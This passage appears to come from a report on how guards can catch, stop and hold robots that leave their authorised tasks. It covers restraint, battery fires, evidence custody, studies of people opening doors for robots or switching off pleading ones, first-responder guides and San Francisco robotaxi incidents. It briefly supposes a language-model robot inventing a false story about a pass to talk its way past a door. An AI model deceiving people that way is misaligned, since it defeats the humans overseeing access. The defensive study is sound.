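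A guard's hands are most at risk where two rigid parts of the robot close on each other. On a robot dog, this happens between the upper and lower leg at every step, and on a humanoid at the elbows, knees and armpits. ISO/TS 15066 allows less force on a trapped finger than in a brief impact, because the pressure lasts longer than half a second. Guards should hold the body or a fixed handle, from behind, and keep their fingers away from any joint even if the robot has stopped, since it may start again.

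A legged robot also reacts when someone pulls it, because its balance software treats the pull as a disturbance and makes the robot step or swing a limb to correct it. The robot may therefore seem to fight back although nobody has commanded it to. If the correction fails, the robot falls, possibly onto the person holding it. Two people can lower a 35 kg humanoid to the floor if they have agreed beforehand who takes which side, but a person holding it alone should let go if it starts to topple.

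### Nets, tethers, lifting gear and locked rooms

A net keeps the guard's hands out of the robot's joints and can tangle legs that no guard could safely hold. It is less useful against wheeled robots, which may drive over it, and it makes a walking humanoid fall. Nobody seems to have published trials of nets against ground robots, so a site relying on one should test it on its own robot, with a mat underneath.

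The strength that a tether needs depends on how suddenly it stops the robot:

average force = kinetic energy / stopping distance.

If the rope stretches by 20 cm, the humanoid's 70 joules produce an average pull of 350 newtons. The peak in a springy rope is about twice that, which would briefly drag an 80 kg guard, so the rope should go round a column. Stopping a Dot at full speed over the same distance would take more than 31,000 newtons, the weight of about three tonnes, so a tether is useful only once a Dot has stopped.

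Lifting a robot off the ground removes its grip, so it can hardly travel. Laboratories often hang humanoids from a frame for this reason, but the limbs remain dangerous. In another case that Infobae describes, a robot hanging from a hook by its head began to flail its arms towards two technicians, who turned it round and disconnected it. For a wheeled robot, raising the driven wheels a few centimetres with a trolley jack has the same effect with less risk.

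Locking a robot in a room takes the fewest guards. They can leave a door open in front of the robot, block the other ways with tables and close the door behind it without touching the robot. However, many locked doors still open from the inside so that people can escape in a fire. A robot with an arm might turn the inside handle, and one without an arm might set off a motion sensor that releases the lock. The best room has no inside handle or such sensor, no network socket or charging dock, and nothing valuable in it. A space with a step at every exit is enough to hold a K5.

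### Disabling a robot by force

The Massachusetts State Police lost a robot to gunfire on 6 March 2024. They had sent Roscoe, a Spot robot, into a house in Hyannis where a man had fired a rifle at officers. WBZ NewsRadio's *Roscoe The "Robot Dog" Takes Bullets For State Police* reports that Roscoe opened doors and climbed stairs. According to CBS News' *Wounded Boston Dynamics robot may have saved "real dog" or officer* (2024), the man knocked it over and went upstairs, but it righted itself and followed him. He knocked it over again and aimed the rifle at it, and the police lost contact with it. They later found that three bullets had hit it and it no longer worked. The man also shot at another police robot before tear gas made him surrender, as WBUR (2024) reports.

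Knocking Roscoe over gained the man only a short time. A guard who topples a robot dog has to pin it, net it or take out its battery before it gets up. The rifle stopped Roscoe, but CBS News does not report which shot did it. A lost radio link is poor evidence that a robot has stopped, because a robot on a recorded route could keep walking after a bullet destroyed its antenna.

Most guards have no rifle, and in a data centre a bullet that misses the robot may hit a colleague or a server. A guard using a hammer or an axe has to stand within reach of the robot's limbs. Whether guards may lawfully damage a robot also needs to be settled beforehand. Force makes most sense when the robot is about to hurt somebody and nothing else can stop it in time.

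The battery is the other reason to avoid force. A Spot battery holds 605 watt-hours, or about 2.2 million joules, roughly 50,000 times the robot's kinetic energy at top walking speed. A lithium cell damaged by a bullet or a heavy blow can short-circuit and heat up until it ignites neighbouring cells, a process called thermal runaway. CBS News mentions no fire in Roscoe's case, although the robot was hit three times.

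Robomart's *Emergency Response Guide & Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) tells firefighters to treat any fire in the RM5 as a battery fire. The robot's battery is 30 times as large as Spot's. Firefighters should use large amounts of water, keep their distance and keep watching afterwards, because the battery can smoulder and reignite. They should not cut the orange high-voltage cables. Water that gets into the battery can produce hydrogen or toxic hydrogen fluoride, and the fire may start later.

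The advice to use large amounts of water is hard to follow in a server hall, where the water could do more damage than the robot. A robot that has fallen hard or been struck or shot should go outdoors on a trolley, well away from buildings and other robots, as soon as it is safe to move. If it is hissing, smoking or hot, guards should leave it alone and call the fire service.

### Custody after capture

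Guards who have caught a robot still have to stop it from moving or transmitting, and preserve the evidence of why it left its authorised task. Published guidance on this is scarce. Robomart's guide comes closest, although it is written for police and firefighters and covers only one 1,000 kg vehicle.

The guide begins with how to immobilise the robot. Responders press the emergency stop, turn off a low-voltage switch behind a panel on the left side and chock the wheels. To tow the robot, they strap it by the wheels to a flatbed lorry and make sure that nobody switches it on again by accident. Anyone can release the brakes by holding the ignition switch for 20 seconds, which helps in pushing the robot aside but could send it rolling down a slope. A guard is unlikely to guess any of this, so a site should ask for similar instructions for every robot it admits.

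Guards should restrain the robot before isolating it from radio, because its owner may have set it to walk back to its dock when it loses the link. As Surve and colleagues point out, humanoids depend on networked software and receive updates over the air, so whoever controls the account could alter or erase a captured robot's software remotely. Blocking the robot on the site's Wi-Fi is quick but leaves any mobile or Bluetooth connection open. A closed metal container may block all of these connections, and guards can test it by leaving a phone inside and ringing it.

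Removing a robot's battery stops it from moving or transmitting, but also erases anything stored only in working memory, which may include an attacker's program. If the battery is undamaged and the container blocks radio, guards can cut power to the motors and leave the computer running for a specialist. If the battery may be damaged, safety matters more than preserving the evidence. Some robots make removal easy, such as DoorDash's Dot, which has a removable battery so that it can work all day.

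Much of the evidence is outside the robot or will not last long. Robomart asks responders to photograph any damage and call soon, so that it can preserve telemetry and video before newer recordings replace them. Within minutes of an incident, the site should ask the robot's operator, whoever it is, to preserve the same data. Because the operator may be at fault, the site also needs its own copies of the camera footage and door records, and a written list of who handled the robot and when. A specialist who copies the robot's storage can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the copy, which would reveal any later change.

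The other robots under the same control need checking immediately. If the cause was a bad update, a wrong map or a stolen login, every robot that shares it could stray next. The site can halt those robots, suspend their passes and compare their software versions, maps and recent commands with those of the captured one. Because a compromised G1 could attack others nearby, the captured robot should stay out of Bluetooth range of the rest, which rules out its usual charging dock. People will have to walk the patrols until the checks finish.

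## Experiments on whether people stop robots

Locked doors and stop buttons contain a robot only if people keep the doors shut and press the buttons. Researchers have tested whether people do this, mostly with students and office staff, and many participants helped the robot. Some of this behaviour looks like overtrust, which means believing without good reason that a robot is harmless or has permission.

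### Opening a door for a robot

Piggybacking means entering through a secure door because an authorised person holds it open. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested whether a robot could piggyback into two Harvard University dormitories on evenings in March 2016. They placed a Turtlebot, a small wheeled research robot, beside a door that opens with a resident's card. A hidden operator steered it and chose its phrases from a short list. When someone approached, the robot asked to be let in, and added "Please!" if they walked on. The door closed too quickly for the robot to slip in behind anyone, so it needed a person to hold the door or press the wheelchair button.

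In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of Robot Grub, a made-up delivery company, and said it was making a delivery. In others it stood inside the building and asked to be let out. The 72 trials involved 108 people, some alone and others in groups of two to five. None of them knew about the experiment until a researcher interviewed them afterwards. The numbers who helped were as follows.

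| Robot's request | Appearance | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| To enter | plain | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter | cookie delivery | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |
| To leave | plain | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |

A box of cookies raised the robot's success rate with lone residents from 19% to 76%. The samples are small, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance. The results are consistent with a true rate between 4% and 46% without the cookies and between 53% and 92% with them.

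Booth and colleagues also conclude that people were as likely to let the robot out as in. That is too strong, because with only 10 people asked to let it out and 16 asked to let it in, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, four of the ten let the robot out, which is a warning to guards who have locked a stray robot in a room, because a robot that can speak can ask a passer-by to open the door.

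A sign at every secure door told residents not to let others in behind them, and less than a week earlier an email had warned students about thieves who got in that way. One group asked the robot whether it had "swipe", meaning a valid card, but let it in when it merely repeated its request. According to Robohub's *In automation we trust*, only one of the 108 participants asked about card access.

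In 15 trials someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. People who did not mention a bomb helped in 29 of 57 trials. The interview questions may explain why those who mentioned a bomb appear more helpful. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked people who had refused why they refused. Helpers therefore had more reason to bring up a bomb, and may have thought of one only when the interviewer asked.

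It is also unclear how many of the 13 were overtrusting the robot. An article in Communications of the ACM defines overtrust as misjudging a risk by underestimating the chance that the robot will fail, the loss if it does, or both. A student who thought a bomb possible but very unlikely was probably right about the odds. But several hundred other residents would have shared the loss, so a building has good reason to set a rule about its doors rather than leave the decision to whoever is standing there.

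Office workers under a stricter rule did little better. *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) describes a test at a building in Ghent, Belgium, with a public library on the lower floors and a technology incubator and a microelectronics institute at the top. Staff opened the secure area with personal badges and had strict instructions to let nobody in. The researchers placed a Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, near the entrance, and a hidden operator asked staff through it to hold the door. *Social exposure* (2019), from the security company Kaspersky, had already announced the results as joint research with Ghent University.

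Of 20 people, eight let Pepper in, eight ignored it and four challenged it and refused to let it in. The researchers then gave the robot a pizza box and put it back at the entrance around lunchtime. Staff admitted it in every one of about a dozen encounters. The pizza gave the robot an obvious purpose and a reason for not opening the door itself. However, some staff may already have seen the robot that day or heard about it, so the pizza may not fully explain the change.

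Human intruders also often succeed at piggybacking. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed employees into restricted parts of airports in 71 of 75 attempts in 1999. Airport security was looser then, and an agent in a jacket looks more like a colleague than a Turtlebot does, but the 95% success rate still suggests that much of the problem is a habit of holding doors that predates robots. Measures against human piggybacking, such as a vestibule that admits one badge-holder at a time, should therefore work against robots as well.

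People do not always comply with robots. In April 2022, Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues had students follow a delivery robot around a university library in Nevada and drop off its packages (*Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*). One route ended at an emergency exit, where the robot stopped, beeped and waited for a minute, but nobody opened the door. This is weaker evidence of caution than it seems, because the robot never asked in words and several students did not know what they were supposed to do. In a separate trial at another door, people understood only when the robot spoke.

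In the same study, all three students who saw the robot nudge the emergency exit concluded that it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it. This is a better reason for optimism, since it suggests that people notice when a robot bumps into things. But a robot with a wrong map or a competent hijacker may drive normally and go unnoticed.

### A robot that can wait for the next person

Refusing to help a robot does not stop it. Most of the Harvard residents who were alone and did not open the door walked past, and one backed off and used another entrance 20 metres away. The robot stayed where it was and could ask the next person.

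Suppose each passer-by lets the robot in with probability h, reports or removes it with probability r, and otherwise walks on. If people keep coming and act independently, the chance that the robot gets in before anyone stops it is

P(robot gets in) = h / (h + r).

One of the 16 lone residents who met the plain robot reported it. He had just passed the dormitory's security guard, and when the robot spoke to him he froze, shouted for the guard and ran to him. With h = 3/16 and r = 1/16, the robot gets in three times out of four, even though each resident has only a 19% chance of opening the door. In Ghent, the figure would be 8/(8 + 4), or two in three, if every challenge had led to the robot's removal.

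Teaching staff to ignore unknown robots could therefore achieve nothing. If it halved both the number who open the door and the number who report the robot, the robot's chance of getting in would be the same. To keep that chance below one in ten, more than nine people must report the robot for every one who opens the door. A site with few passers-by at night has some protection, but only if a patrol finds the robot before the morning shift arrives.

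The guard in the Harvard incident is the only one in any of these experiments. He knew about the study when he let both the resident and the robot into the building, so his decision is not evidence of what an uninformed guard would do.

### Switching off a robot that objects

A robot's speech is also an obstacle when someone tries to switch it off. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play a code-breaking game for eight minutes with an iCat, a 38 cm robot with a movable face. The researchers told participants that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards by turning a dial, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the time came, the robot begged them not to switch it off.

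All 38 people whose results counted switched the robot off, but some took a long time. Those who had played with a clever, agreeable robot took 34.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.8 seconds for those whose robot was neither. Each average comes from about ten people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Eleven years later, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) ran a larger version with 85 people, nearly all students, and a small humanoid robot called Nao (*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*). Each participant spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities and answering questions with the robot, then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For half of them, Nao then pleaded to stay on and claimed to be scared.

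Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Some said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or afraid of doing something wrong.

The most useful comparison for guards is between participants who were told to switch the robot off and those who had a choice. None of the 38 who were told to switch it off left it on, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%, while 30% of those with a choice left it on. The robots and their pleas also differed, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. However, Horstmann and colleagues mention two further experiments that also suggest people follow instructions to act against a robot. In one, every participant followed orders to give a robot what they took to be electric shocks of increasing strength,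 and in the other, every participant smashed a small robot with a hammer when told to.

Instructions did not remove the hesitation, and when a robot is moving, hesitation can matter as much as refusal. Bartneck and colleagues' two averages differed by 23 seconds. In the earlier example of a remote stop, an extra delay of that length would cut the chance of halting the fast robot in time from 0.85 to about 0.5. Someone who had never played a game with the robot would probably hesitate less.

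Nao's plea lengthened the average hesitation from 4.7 to 10 seconds. The delay was longest, at 14.4 seconds, when the robot had talked only about the task, compared with 6.2 seconds when it had joked and chatted. The researchers had expected the reverse. They suggest that an emotional plea from a businesslike robot clashed with the impression people had formed of it. A patrol robot that has never said anything personal is more like the businesslike Nao, so a sudden plea from it might delay a guard for longer. But individual times varied widely, and a few very slow people may account for much of the 14.4-second average.

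However, the plea made no clear difference to hesitation among participants with strongly negative attitudes to robots. Guards with such attitudes may therefore be well suited to stopping a robot.

Many participants in the same experiment found the robot's off button hard to use. An instructor had pointed out Nao's button at the start and explained that holding it down would shut the robot off, but only 36 of the 71 people who later tried managed it on the first attempt. Eight needed between four and seven attempts, and eleven needed the experimenter's help. They had this trouble even though they were sitting next to a small, stationary robot in a quiet room, so guards may need to practise using the button more than once.

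Briggs and Scheutz, in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, found that a robot's verbal protests and signs of distress could lead people to behave more ethically. A manufacturer might reasonably add such a protest to discourage vandals, in which case a guard reaching for the stop button would hear a plea that no attacker had added.

### Following a robot in an emergency

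People have also followed robots they had just seen perform unreliably. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), a robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room. According to Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, the robot guided 13 of them efficiently and took the other 13 by a roundabout route. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that when participants opened the door, they saw the same robot, lit up and labelled as an emergency guide. It was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by, and all 26 followed it.

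The team then tested 16 more participants to find out what would make people stop following the robot. In some trials the robot broke down on the way to the room, and an experimenter said so. In others it pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. R&D World (2016) reports that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit.

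The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Their own data also fit a simpler explanation. Wagner reports that few participants noticed the exit sign and that they rated the emergency as not very realistic. A person who suspects that the smoke is part of an experiment would see little risk in following the robot. Washburn and colleagues add that volunteers have already agreed to take part in a study, and that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. This objection applies to the evacuation and switch-off experiments, but much less to the Harvard one, whose participants were on their way home and had not agreed to take part in a study.

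A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning the 112 participants, and about 95% followed a robot to a more distant and less familiar exit. Wagner worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. Participants may also have followed the robot partly because of the researchers' authority. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes a procedure in which an experimenter introduces the robot and tells the participant that it will guide them.

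*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports a simulation in which most participants followed a crowd running to a different exit instead of the robot. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that an explanation from the robot persuaded some participants in a similar simulated emergency to follow it rather than the crowd.

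Simulations can also mislead. Participants in earlier simulated evacuations did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so the Georgia Tech team wrongly expected people in a real corridor to ignore such a robot. A site could get an equally wrong answer by asking its guards in a questionnaire whether they would obey a stray robot.

### How far the results apply to guards

No published experiment seems to have tested how trained guards, unaware of the test, respond to a robot that should not be there. No one appears to have repeated the Harvard or Ghent door tests with a walking humanoid, or with a robot that converses through a language model. The Turtlebot repeated itself when asked about its card, but a robot connected to a current AI system could have invented a plausible story about a new pass that had not been activated yet.

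The participants also had less to lose than guards. A guard who lets a robot in may lose his job, while a student faces no penalty. One student admitted that she had opened the door only to share the scene on Snapchat. Guards also refuse people as part of their ordinary work, so refusing a robot should feel less rude to them than it does to students. For these reasons, the Harvard figures probably overstate how often a guard would open the door.

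These results are much less informative about the more likely mistake of seeing the site's own robot in the wrong corridor and doing nothing. The large numbers of people who walked past at Harvard and in Ghent may be more relevant to that mistake. Whether guards would do the same depends on what they have learned to expect from the robot, and there are reasonable arguments in both directions.

Booth and colleagues think that overtrust may be fragile, because people would be unlikely to go on trusting robots as much if they had heard of an actual break-in by one. The switch-off experiments support this view, since nearly everyone who was given a direct order carried it out.

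However, both door experiments took place in buildings that already had a rule. Harvard residents let the robot in despite signs and an email, and Ghent staff admitted the pizza robot every time despite strict instructions. But those rules were written with human intruders in mind, and people may not have realised that they also applied to a robot carrying a pizza. A rule that mentions robots would at least remove that excuse. It could say that nobody may open a door for a robot and that anyone a robot asks for help must call the guard post. The second requirement is important because it increases the number of reports as well as reducing the number of open doors.

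If staff can get their lunch only by letting the delivery robot in, they will let it in, and after a few weeks no one will follow the rule against it. A shelf for deliveries on the public side of the door solves this better than another reminder.

**Familiarity.** People may become less likely to stop robots as robots become more common. Many of the people who met the plain Turtlebot called the situation "weird" and could not tell what the robot was for. Nobody gave that as a reason for their decision in the delivery trials, where the robot carried a box of cookies. Once robots are common, people will assume that a robot has a job even without the cookies. On a site with its own patrol robot, they already know its job and may have voted on its name. Booth and colleagues expect that people who treat a robot as a social being will find it uncivil to keep it out, even when they know the risk.

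Familiarity has some benefits for guards too. The novelty that made groups laugh and open the door will wear off. Staff who see the robot daily also learn how it normally behaves, so they ought to find it odd when a robot that usually opens doors with its own pass asks for help.

Familiarity seems more likely to make people less likely to stop a stray robot, because it helps only when the robot does something unusual. Training therefore has to name the site's own robots. A general warning about suspicious machines would direct attention to unfamiliar robots, which people already treat with some suspicion.

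It may take two people to hold a robot, but a pair of guards may be less likely than a lone guard to stop one. At Harvard, groups let the plain robot in far more often than lone residents did. Booth and colleagues suggest groupthink as a reason: people may have felt reassured by the others' presence and kept their doubts to themselves. Wolfert and colleagues noticed the same tendency among larger groups of staff and attribute it to a diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that somebody else will deal with the problem. Groups of friends coming home in the evening are a poor model of a guard team, but it is easy for the control room to name which guard decides before a pair sets out.

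A site could replace most of this guesswork with its own trials. An operator sends the patrol robot to a door it has no permission to use, has it ask for help, and records whether each passer-by opens the door, walks on or reports it. The robot should approach both individuals and pairs, sometimes carrying a parcel, and some of the people it meets should be guards who have had no warning. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one person in twenty would open the door, the site needs 59 trials in a row in which nobody opens it. At one or two trials a week, that would take most of a year, and staff will hear about the trials long before then. This happened at Harvard, where the researchers had to exclude about ten people who had already heard about the robot. If the news makes staff more suspicious of robots at doors, the site will lose some data but become more secure.

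## Procedures and legal powers of guards

In the two switch-off experiments, everyone who was told to switch the robot off did so. A written procedure gives a guard the same kind of instruction, and it can order the steps so that they still work when nobody answers the telephone. Most published procedures are for police officers and firefighters dealing with driverless cars. Much of their content also applies to guards, because in both cases there is no driver to talk to and the people who can move the machine are elsewhere.

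### What the published guides cover

Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) starts with a telephone number, then covers how to recognise the car, immobilise it, deal with direct hazards, reach the occupants and tow it away. Robomart uses a similar order for its delivery vehicle, starting with a hotline and moving on to identification, pulling the vehicle over, making an emergency stop and turning off the power. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), for its electric Jaguar robotaxis, also covers how to keep the car from rolling away, how to disconnect its two batteries and where not to cut.

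Guides for smaller robots are less detailed. Serve Robotics runs delivery robots on pavements, and its *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)* describes briefings and quick-reference sheets for emergency services, and round-the-clock centres that can pause, reroute or disable a robot. Boston Dynamics advises people to keep about two metres from a Spot while its motors are on, and a button at the rear of the robot locks the motors off. For the LD-250, a wheeled robot that carries loads indoors, the *LD-250 Platform User's Guide* allows only qualified people to move the robot by hand, and only when they must. Pushing it takes significant effort and can injure someone. Few night guards will qualify unless the site trains them.

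All these guides mainly cover robots that have crashed, broken down or got in the way. They don't deal with a robot that may be about to go through the next door, so a site has to take the steps for that from its procedures for human intruders.

| Step | What the guard or control room does | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | identifies the robot and checks the list of authorised tasks | robot guides, except for the list |
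| Clear people away | keeps staff out of the robot's path | fire and intruder procedures |
| Call the operator | asks what the robot is doing | robot guides |
| Order a stop | presses a stop control or asks the operator to stop the robot | robot guides |
| Close doors and cancel the pass | confines the robot | intruder procedures |
| Approach | comes from behind, clear of the limbs | partly robot guides |
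| Disable | cuts the power or takes out the battery | robot guides |
| Secure | stops the robot from rolling or restarting, and preserves evidence | robot guides for the robot, intruder procedures for the evidence |

Guards can easily set a stopped robot moving again by resetting its emergency stop. The University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop* warns that a robot may still have its old destination set and will immediately try to reach it. If a stray robot was heading for a server hall, a guard who releases the button to push it aside could therefore send it back towards the hall.

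Robot makers also give different advice on battery fires. Robomart recommends large amounts of water, while the LD-250 manual lists foam, dry-chemical and carbon dioxide extinguishers. The guard post needs the maker's fire instructions for each robot on the site.

Nuclear plants have the most detailed rules for guards, but these are written for human attackers. Under the American regulation, 10 CFR 73.55, a plant must assess a threat by a method set in advance, start to interdict and neutralise it, and notify the police. The plant must also instruct armed guards to use enough force to counter the force directed at them. A robot filming a control panel directs no force at anyone, so the plant has to specify in its own procedures what guards may do to it.

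Makers seldom write their guides for private guards. Robomart restricts its guide to fire, police, ambulance and other authorised emergency staff. Waymo reports on its page for first responders that it has trained more than 35,000 of them in person. It also offers an online course built with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA). GHSA says the course is for police, firefighters, ambulance crews and tow-truck operators. The course takes about half an hour, according to *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles*, and covers how to disable autonomous driving and disconnect the battery. A guard could learn as much about a patrol robot in the same time.

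Even trained responders have little guidance for when a robot does not react. In Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, a writer with first-responder training read the slides and found no advice for that case beyond calling the number on the car. Some fire departments are only now preparing training for delivery robots. 1st Responder News' *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity* reports that Jersey City's fire department was still working on an orientation with the operator Avride after a delivery robot disrupted a fire scene.

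### Driverless cars and emergency crews in San Francisco

San Francisco has the longest public record of emergency crews dealing with robots in the wrong place. Mission Local (2023) published 55 reports that the city's fire department had written by August 2023 about driverless cars interfering with its work. Four of them date from 21 March, when windstorms brought down a record number of trees. Nearly 500 self-driving cars were on the city's streets each day, some with safety drivers. KALW (2023) reports that police officers smashed windows to disable some of the cars and that fire engines had to back up and take another road.

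Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the state regulator that it was not her department's job to "babysit" driverless vehicles. The agenda for the same meeting, in the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), included the questions of how crews should clear a car that was blocking them and how quickly.

The log is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often. Crews wrote it while in dispute with the companies and may have left out minor cases. Incidents later fell, but *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline* attributes most of the fall to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, taking its cars off the road after one dragged a pedestrian. Fewer cars would mean fewer incidents even if crews and companies had learned nothing.

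The best evidence on telephone support comes from a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation blacked out about 30% of the city, and more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

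San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo apologised and said a surge in its cars' requests for remote help had delayed its answers.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the state regulator that cars had obstructed responders in a "small number of instances". *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Three such instances would be about 0.2% of those stoppages, so Waymo's description is fair as a proportion. But the true number may be higher, since SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the regulator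 that the effect on responders was difficult to measure.

The blackout made several layers fail together by stopping the cars, overloading the people who supervised them and blocking the line on which emergency staff could ask for help. If the 1,600 stoppages were spread over three hours and each took a remote assistant five minutes (both durations are invented), the company would need about 45 assistants doing nothing else. An operator with robots at many sites could face the same queue after a bad software update, because guards at every site would call at once.

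### California's time limits

California has since responded to the complaints about unanswered calls with a law that took effect on 1 July 2026. Under the law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), the person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. Police officers and firefighters must also have access to the car's manual override if it has one.

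| Duty of the company | Time limit | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency telephone line | 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
| Connect an official who uses the car's voice link | 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area that an official has closed | 2 minutes | 1 July 2026 |
| Avoid blocking emergency responders | fines after 30 minutes | 2028 |

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its cars, not to the time the cars take to leave. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) amended its own rule to match the law on this point, according to its statement of reasons. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that cars already inside a closed area must leave and that the DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate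 the closure. An electronic closure is a geofence set up at short notice, and it will not stop a vehicle that has lost track of its position or lost its communications link.

The last row of the table comes from the bill SB 1246. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports the 30-minute threshold, and *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026) puts the fines at up to $10,000. The bill also sets standards for local technicians who deal with stuck cars. In August 2026, the law did not yet require companies to send anyone to the scene (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author, wanted responders to reach somebody who can act, "not a corporate voicemail", as his office's press release put it.

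Federal rules on vehicle design could override California's compulsory voice link because it is a design requirement, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. A bill in Congress, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would require response plans and a 24-hour hotline and give officials a way to close areas (KQED, 2026).

There seem to be no published figures on how often companies have met the limits since July, so the evidence on compliance is indirect. In spring 2026, before the limits applied, emergency officials from Austin and San Francisco told the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, that Waymo's performance was "backsliding". Jalopnik reports that they waited up to three minutes to reach an operator, six times the coming limit. *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (Newsradio 600 KOGO, 2026) reports that in July the regulator warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking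 responders and wanted changes by the end of the month.

KQED also reports that on 4 July, three days after the limits took effect, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours. That did not necessarily break the new law, since the limits apply only once an official calls or closes an area.

The November evidence is more serious. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) quotes the DMV calling this an "imminent hazard". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas. Construction zones are restricted areas where people work, and a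 well-funded company under close supervision could not reliably keep its vehicles out of them.

California police can now also send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. In an earlier case in Phoenix, the police dispatch record read "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER", according to FireRescue1. Garcia (2026), in *Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery*, dates the California process to 1 July and expects it to affect how companies respond to crashes.

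These duties don't directly help a guard in a data centre, because the law covers driverless vehicles that operate on public roads under a state permit. Its definition of an emergency response official names dispatchers, police officers and first responders. The list is open-ended, but a private guard would have trouble claiming to be covered by it. A site can write the same duties into its contract with a robot's operator, including answering calls within 30 seconds and having an employee on the line who can stop the robot.

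### One robot, minute by minute

Suppose a data centre leases a Spot as a patrol robot, and at 02:10 a camera shows it in a corridor near the server hall, where none of its authorised tasks should take it. One officer is in the control room and one guard is three minutes away. The times below are illustrative.

| Minutes after the alarm | Step | Does it need the operator to answer? |
|---|---|---|
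| 0:00 | The officer checks the camera and the task list | no |
| 0:30 | The officer cancels the robot's pass and locks the corridor doors | no, if the site controls the passes |
| 1:00 | The officer sends the guard and warns staff to keep away | no |
| 1:15 | The officer telephones the operator | yes |
| 1:45 | The operator finds no late change to the task and stops the robot | yes |
| 4:00 | The guard arrives and, if the robot is still moving, presses its stop button | no, if the guard has practised |
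| 5:00 | The guard takes out the battery | no, if the maker's instructions are at the guard post |
| 10:00 | The operator saves the logs and checks its other robots | yes |

Even if the operator never answers, this site confines the robot within a minute and stops it in a little over four minutes. The main drawback is that the robot can film the corridor for two more minutes.

The robot gets much further if the officer telephones first, as the makers' guides direct. Walking at 1.6 m/s, it covers 48 m in the half minute before the doors lock. If the officer first spends three minutes trying to reach the operator, the robot covers 336 m, enough to reach the server hall on most sites. With a 53-minute wait, it could cover 5 km. The officer should therefore complete every step that can be done alone before telephoning, or have a second person make the call. People in the corridor must still have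 a way out when the doors are locked.

The telephone number on a robot may not be the best one for a guard to call. Serve Robotics puts a customer service number on its robots in raised lettering and braille, with staff available during operating hours. A guard who calls that number at night may not reach the 24-hour centre that the company offers to emergency services. The guard post should have the emergency number for each operator whose robots come near the site, and someone should call each number at three in the morning once or twice a year to time the answer.

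If the operator answers but sees the robot where it belongs, the officer should trust the camera and ask for a stop anyway.

### Disabling first or asking first

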